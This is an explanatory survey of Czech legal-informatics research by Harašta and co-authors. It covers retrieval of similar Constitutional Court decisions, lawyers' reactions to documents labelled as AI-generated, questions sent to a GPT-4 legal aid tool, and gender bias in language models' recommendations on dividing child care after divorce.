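The model that divides Czech decisions into parts needed Czech examples, which people had to mark up by hand. In *Lex Rosetta* (2021), Šavelka, Harašta, Novotná and their co-authors tested whether examples from other countries could replace them. They used multilingual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Because a sentence and its translation get similar lists, a model that works from these lists depends much less on the language. Models trained on decisions from one country also worked on decisions from another; one trained on American administrative decisions, for instance, could be used on Italian criminal ones. Training on material from several countries at once made the models more robust on texts from a new setting.

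Embeddings can also help a lawyer find decisions similar to a given one, even if nobody has cited them. In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, Novotná and Harašta (2025) compared ways of doing this for the Constitutional Court, whose judges and staff spend much of their time on such searches. They presented the work at JURIX, an annual conference on legal information systems.

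The researchers collected the court's 91,324 decisions up to September 2024 and kept the 34,441 that were longer than 10,000 characters, since the shorter ones are mostly formal rejections. They used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI and a BERT model, a smaller and older type of language model, which they trained from scratch on about 30,000 of the court's decisions. For each of 2,000 decisions, both models found the most similar others. A result counted as relevant if its keywords, which court staff choose from a list of 713, overlapped enough with those of the original decision. Rare keywords counted for more.

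On average, 26% of the general OpenAI model's first ten results were relevant, compared with 11% for the BERT model. The OpenAI model used only the section of each decision that describes the facts, while the BERT model used the whole text. When the BERT model also used only the facts, its score fell to 7%. Novotná and Harašta had expected the facts alone to work better, because a long decision covers many topics that blur together in a single embedding.

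Even 26% looks poor, but Novotná and Harašta argue that this is partly because of the keywords, which a changing staff has assigned without formal rules since 1993. As an example, they take five decisions on whether the right against self-incrimination protects a suspect who refuses to give a DNA sample. A lawyer researching this question should find all five, but under the stricter of the study's two thresholds, only three of the ten possible pairs would count as a match.

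They support the argument with a less convincing calculation. In a typical year a decision has three keywords, and the staff's choices are about as varied as if they used 118 keywords equally often. Two decisions would then share about 0.08 keywords on average (3²/118), and 93% of pairs would share none. But this formula assumes that the two decisions' keywords are independent, which is reasonable only for decisions picked at random. Similar decisions should share more keywords, even with careless labelling, so the calculation exaggerates how far the keywords explain the low scores.

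However, the noise affects both models and is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Novotná and Harašta attribute the gap to the far greater amount and variety of text used to train the OpenAI model. Their own model was also trained only to fill in missing words, not to find similar documents, so a legal model trained for that task might perform much better. They plan to extend their model's training and to have judges and judicial assistants assess the results alongside the keywords.

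## How lawyers and laypeople respond to language models

Since 2024, Harašta has also studied how people respond to legal text written by language models. Readers can distrust a sound document or believe a doubtful answer, so he and his co-authors treat a model's performance and people's perception of it as separate subjects.

### Documents labelled as AI-generated

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harašta, Novotná and Šavelka (2024) asked whether lawyers think less of a document when they believe a language model wrote it. They wrote two versions of an acknowledgement of debt, a one-page document in which a tenant confirms that he owes rent. One version had about 200 words, and the other was more detailed, with about 250. They used no AI for either, but the participants did not know this. A coloured label at the top and bottom of each document described it as AI-generated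 or human-crafted.

The 75 people who completed the survey, 42 law students and 33 lawyers, each rated both documents. For 39 participants, the short document had the AI label and the long one the human label. For the other 36, the labels were reversed. Participants generally preferred the long document, so if it had always had the human label, its higher ratings would have looked like a preference for human authors.

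Participants gave marks from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for language and for correctness, which meant meeting the legal conditions and being coherent.

| Average mark | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, both documents | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Correctness, short document | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Correctness, long document | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Language, both documents | 4.55 | 3.97 |

The AI label lowered the correctness mark by roughly half a point for each document, enough to cancel the long document's advantage over the short one. Thirty-five participants rated the human-labelled document higher for correctness, seven rated the AI-labelled one higher, and 33 rated them equally. For language, 43 rated the human-labelled document higher and six the AI-labelled one. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

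The article also gives language marks for each document, but two of them seem to be swapped. It lists 4.11 for the short document and 3.85 for the long one when they carried the AI label. The article's overall averages, 4.13 for the short document and 4.39 for the long one, fit only if those two marks are reversed. If so, the AI label lowered the language mark by 0.5 to 0.6 points for each document.

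Participants could also explain their marks. They complained about style, structure and missing detail, and did so more often when a document was labelled as AI-generated. Nobody complained that either document failed to meet the legal requirements, which the Czech Civil Code sets out in a single section. Harašta and colleagues suggest that the label has the most influence on matters of taste, which would fit earlier research on people's aversion to algorithms.

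The label seemed to affect students more than lawyers. It made a difference of 0.62 points for correctness among students and 0.31 among lawyers. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but with only 33 lawyers, the study could easily have missed a real effect of experience.

Ninety-three percent of participants said software could fully automate such documents. Their most common reason was that they could hardly tell the two documents apart, although they had just given them different marks.

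Harašta and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the use of a language model could bring transparency into conflict with fairness. People who cannot afford a lawyer are the most likely to rely on a model, so they would suffer most if officials judged their documents less favourably because of it. Harašta and colleagues consider this aversion to model-drafted documents a possible bias, alongside racial and gender bias, and think that general guarantees of a fair trial may not be enough to counter it. They call for practical measures but do not specify any. A court could, for example, ask whether a person has checked the document, since a judge can learn more about its reliability from that than from knowing who drafted it.

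Scepticism about AI text can be reasonable. Language models sometimes invent legal sources, and a judge cannot check every citation in a forty-page submission, so a label saying that AI wrote it is useful. The label is much less useful on a one-page document that a lawyer can check completely in a few minutes, so the lower marks in that case look like prejudice.

The experiment used one simple type of document, in Czech, and a small group of volunteers. The researchers did not record the volunteers' previous experience with AI, and they included no sample of judges or officials, although they worry most about those groups' decisions. The format may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants saw the two labels together and had to mark "the AI-generated document" and "the human-crafted document" in turn, whereas a clerk usually has only one document to assess. A mark of 4.21 out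 of 5 is still good, so the results do not show that anyone would have rejected the document. Harašta, Novotná and Šavelka raised the possibility of testing more people, other professions and more complex documents when they presented the study in Czech in *Pojmy a dojmy*.

### Questions put to a legal aid tool

Laypeople who ask a model for legal help often cannot judge its answer. In *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), Michal Kuk and Harašta examined the questions such people ask. Kuk works for Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a law firm and a free legal counselling centre. From May to July 2023, Frank Bold let the public put legal questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model. Kuk built the tool and ran the experiment. Harašta joined only to analyse the questions and had no access to the users' personal data.

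The tool first searched Frank Bold's guides and articles for passages relevant to the user's question, then sent the question and passages to GPT-4. Users received a single answer and could not ask a follow-up. The website warned them that the tool was experimental and that they should verify its answers, ideally with an attorney.

After removing duplicates and irrelevant questions, such as one about the length of a flight from New York to Prague, Kuk and Harašta had 3,847 questions from 1,252 people. Half were no longer than 117 characters, and some were a single word, such as "divorce". The longest had almost 8,500 characters because users pasted in documents or e-mails.

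The researchers read 200 questions to develop three categories, then had a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort the whole collection:

- About 30% contained facts about the user's situation.
- About 65% sought information about the law, while 35% sought advice on what to do.
- About 71% were open questions, while 29% set some requirement for the answer, such as its format.

Users treat a model like a lawyer when they give facts, seek advice and leave the answer open, as a tenant does when she describes a dispute with her landlord and asks what she should do. Only 129 questions, or 3%, did all three. At the other extreme, 117 contained no facts, sought information and restricted the answer, which Kuk and Harašta compare to using a search engine. Nearly all the other questions mixed the two approaches.

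These two numbers are surprisingly low. If the three features were unrelated, about 290 questions would resemble the tenant's (30% × 35% × 71% of 3,847), and about 500 would resemble a search. Perhaps people who describe their situation already know what they want and ask something narrower. GPT-4o may also have applied the categories inconsistently, for instance by treating questions as restrictive merely because they were detailed. Nobody checked its sorting, so there is no way to choose between these explanations. Kuk and Harašta expect that another method could produce quite different proportions.

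Their concerns about privacy are better supported, because Kuk saw the problem himself while removing personal data from the questions. He found the amount of detail some users disclosed "staggering", and probably more than a human lawyer would have needed. The pair suspect that users did not know which facts mattered and feared leaving something out. They also argue that open questions make a model more likely to invent things, but they did not assess the answers, so their data cannot support this.

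Kuk and Harašta doubt that warnings will stop people from using language models, since a personal lawyer is too expensive even for much of the middle class. They want the public to learn more about AI and providers to build in safeguards, so that users do not bear the whole burden.

In October 2026, Mohseni and Spanakis published *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, which built a more detailed classification on the distinction between information and advice. They applied it to 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, recording whether the user wanted guidance, what kind of help they requested and which area of law it concerned. A newer model, GPT-5.6, classified the conversations, and two people then reviewed 200 of them to check whether the user sought guidance. Their review reduced the number of guidance requests in that sample only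 from 88 to 84. Kuk and Harašta's study lacked this kind of check. However, the reviewers were computer scientists rather than lawyers, and they saw the model's answer before giving their own.

Of the 1,367 conversations with legal content, 71% sought practical or personal guidance. That is twice the Czech figure for advice, but the two are not comparable, because "guidance" is a broader category and Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately selected a sample rich in legal conversations. The form of the conversation may matter too. The user asked for guidance only after the opening message in almost a third of the conversations that sought it, according to GPT-5.6. Frank Bold's users could not make a later request in the same conversation, so some who asked for information may have wanted advice next.

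### Dividing child care after a divorce

Advice from a model can also depend on things that should make no difference, such as the user's sex. Harašta and Vašina wrote *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) with Martin Kornel, from the law faculty, and Tomáš Foltýnek, from the university's Faculty of Informatics. They asked four models how a Czech court should divide the care of two children between divorcing parents. The question was timely because, since January 2026, Czech judges have had to set each parent's share of care instead of choosing between types of custody.

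In the scenario, Adam and Eve live in Brno with a daughter and a son. Both work full time, but Eve took parental leave with both children, is three years younger and earns slightly less. A second version tells the same story about "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers gave one parent one of nine problems: depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, excessive gaming, violence against the children, violence against the other parent, excessive control of the children's contacts, or moving the children to Prague without consent.

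They put each combination to each model 20 times. This gave 720 answers per model and 2,880 in total, of which 2,494 were usable. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the largest differences. The table shows the average percentage of care it proposed for the parent with the problem.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
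|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against the other parent | 27.25 | 67.89 | 29.21 | 30.00 |
| Violence against the children | 8.24 | 66.56 | 3.16 | 2.89 |
| Excessive control of the children | 34.50 | 60.00 | 37.22 | 38.42 |
| Moving the children to Prague | 29.06 | 70.00 | 34.38 | 65.00 |
| Heroin use | 19.41 | 5.26 | 19.44 | 10.00 |

A violent Eve received about 41 points more than a violent Adam. Little of this gap seems due to Eve's greater experience of full-time care, because Parent2 had exactly the same history and the neutral parents were only 0.8 points apart. Subtracting that difference leaves about 40 points that parental leave, age, income and the order of the parents do not explain.

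For the move to Prague, Eve again led Adam by about 41 points, but Parent2 led Parent1 by about 31 even without names. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves only about 10 points attributable to the names. The rest is perhaps because the model favored the parent who had looked after the children when they were small.

However, subtracting the neutral answers may hide some gender bias. Harašta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess from the parental leave that Parent2 is the mother, in which case the neutral answers would also contain some bias. A third version in which Adam took the leave and Eve earned more would help to separate the effect of gender from the effect of leave and earnings.

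Averaged over all nine problems, Eve's advantage by the same calculation is about 15 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 5 with GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and zero with Llama 3.3. The paper reports that every model gave Eve more than the neutral baseline, but Llama's average was 40.7% for Eve and 41.6% for Parent2. Not every problem favoured Eve, either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, heroin use reduced her share of care much more than it reduced Adam's.

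The paper reports only averages and standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary, and describes its results as preliminary. Without significance tests, it is hard to know which of the smaller differences are real. Nine problems and four models give 36 comparisons between Adam and Eve, and a few would probably show a gap of several points by chance. Chance does not plausibly explain a 40-point gap when the answers varied as little as they did for partner violence. But even a significant result would only show how a model responds to this one family, because the 20 answers come from repeating the same question.

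A recording error is a more serious worry for the largest gaps. The prompt, reproduced in an annex, asked what percentage of time the children should spend with "each parent". It did not specify which parent to list first or what format to use. The script stored the ratio in a single field and discarded most of the original answers. If a model answered "70/30" without names, the researchers could have credited Eve with Adam's share.

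Some of the figures look as if this happened. If the percentages recorded for Eve were really Adam's, her own share would be 32% for partner violence, 40% for excessive control and 30% for the move to Prague, all close to what Adam received for the same behaviour. For the move, this correction would also remove nearly all of the gap between the neutral parents. GPT-5 nano gave Eve an average of 5.5% for violence against the children, with a standard deviation of 22. At least one answer must therefore have given her around 90% or more, which is a strange recommendation for a mother who regularly injures her children.

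None of this proves an error. Claude Haiku 4.5's low figures for Eve's heroin use and drinking cannot be swapped in this way, so any mix-up affected only some problems. The model may also have mistaken Eve for the victim of the violence, which would be a form of gender bias. The researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a prompt that asks for each parent's share by name, and keeping the full answers.

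A model's preference for mothers could also be an accurate forecast of court decisions. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that reflects this might help someone who wants to know what a court will probably do, even though the law treats parents equally. This argument is a weak defence of the figures for violence, because the same model proposed 30% or less when the violent parent was unnamed.

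Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its percentages may no longer reflect the answers a parent would get. The method is still useful because researchers can give the same story to any new model.

### Transparency and legal judgment

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark artificial content so that software can detect it. In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *Understudied and Crucial*, Harašta wrote that these transparency duties "appear justified" given the growing potential for malicious uses of AI. He added that the effect of AI-generated content depends heavily on how people perceive it, and that researchers have hardly explored this perception in law because they mostly study accuracy and efficiency.

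This is compatible with his warning about labels on legal documents. The Act requires those who publish AI-generated text to disclose its origin mainly when the text informs the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A private acknowledgement of debt would not normally need a visible label. The conflict with fairness would arise if a court or public office introduced a broader duty.

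Harašta has since turned to how language models affect lawyers' own knowledge, the subject of a guest lecture he gave in February at the Faculty of Law Osijek in Croatia (Faculty of Law Osijek, 2026). Lawyers traditionally learn what the law is from statutes, court decisions, commentaries and trusted publishers. According to the faculty's summary, he described generative AI as a new kind of intermediary because it finds sources and also, to some extent, interprets and combines them. He argued that this upsets existing assumptions about legal knowledge and professional judgment, and he discussed how the profession might respond.

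Older intermediaries, such as legal databases, were not neutral either. Harašta's comparison of Czech databases had shown how much a lawyer's results depend on the publisher's editors. But a lawyer who finds a decision in a database still has to read it and work out what it means for the client. With a language model, she can skip that step and may then have no independent way to notice a mistake.
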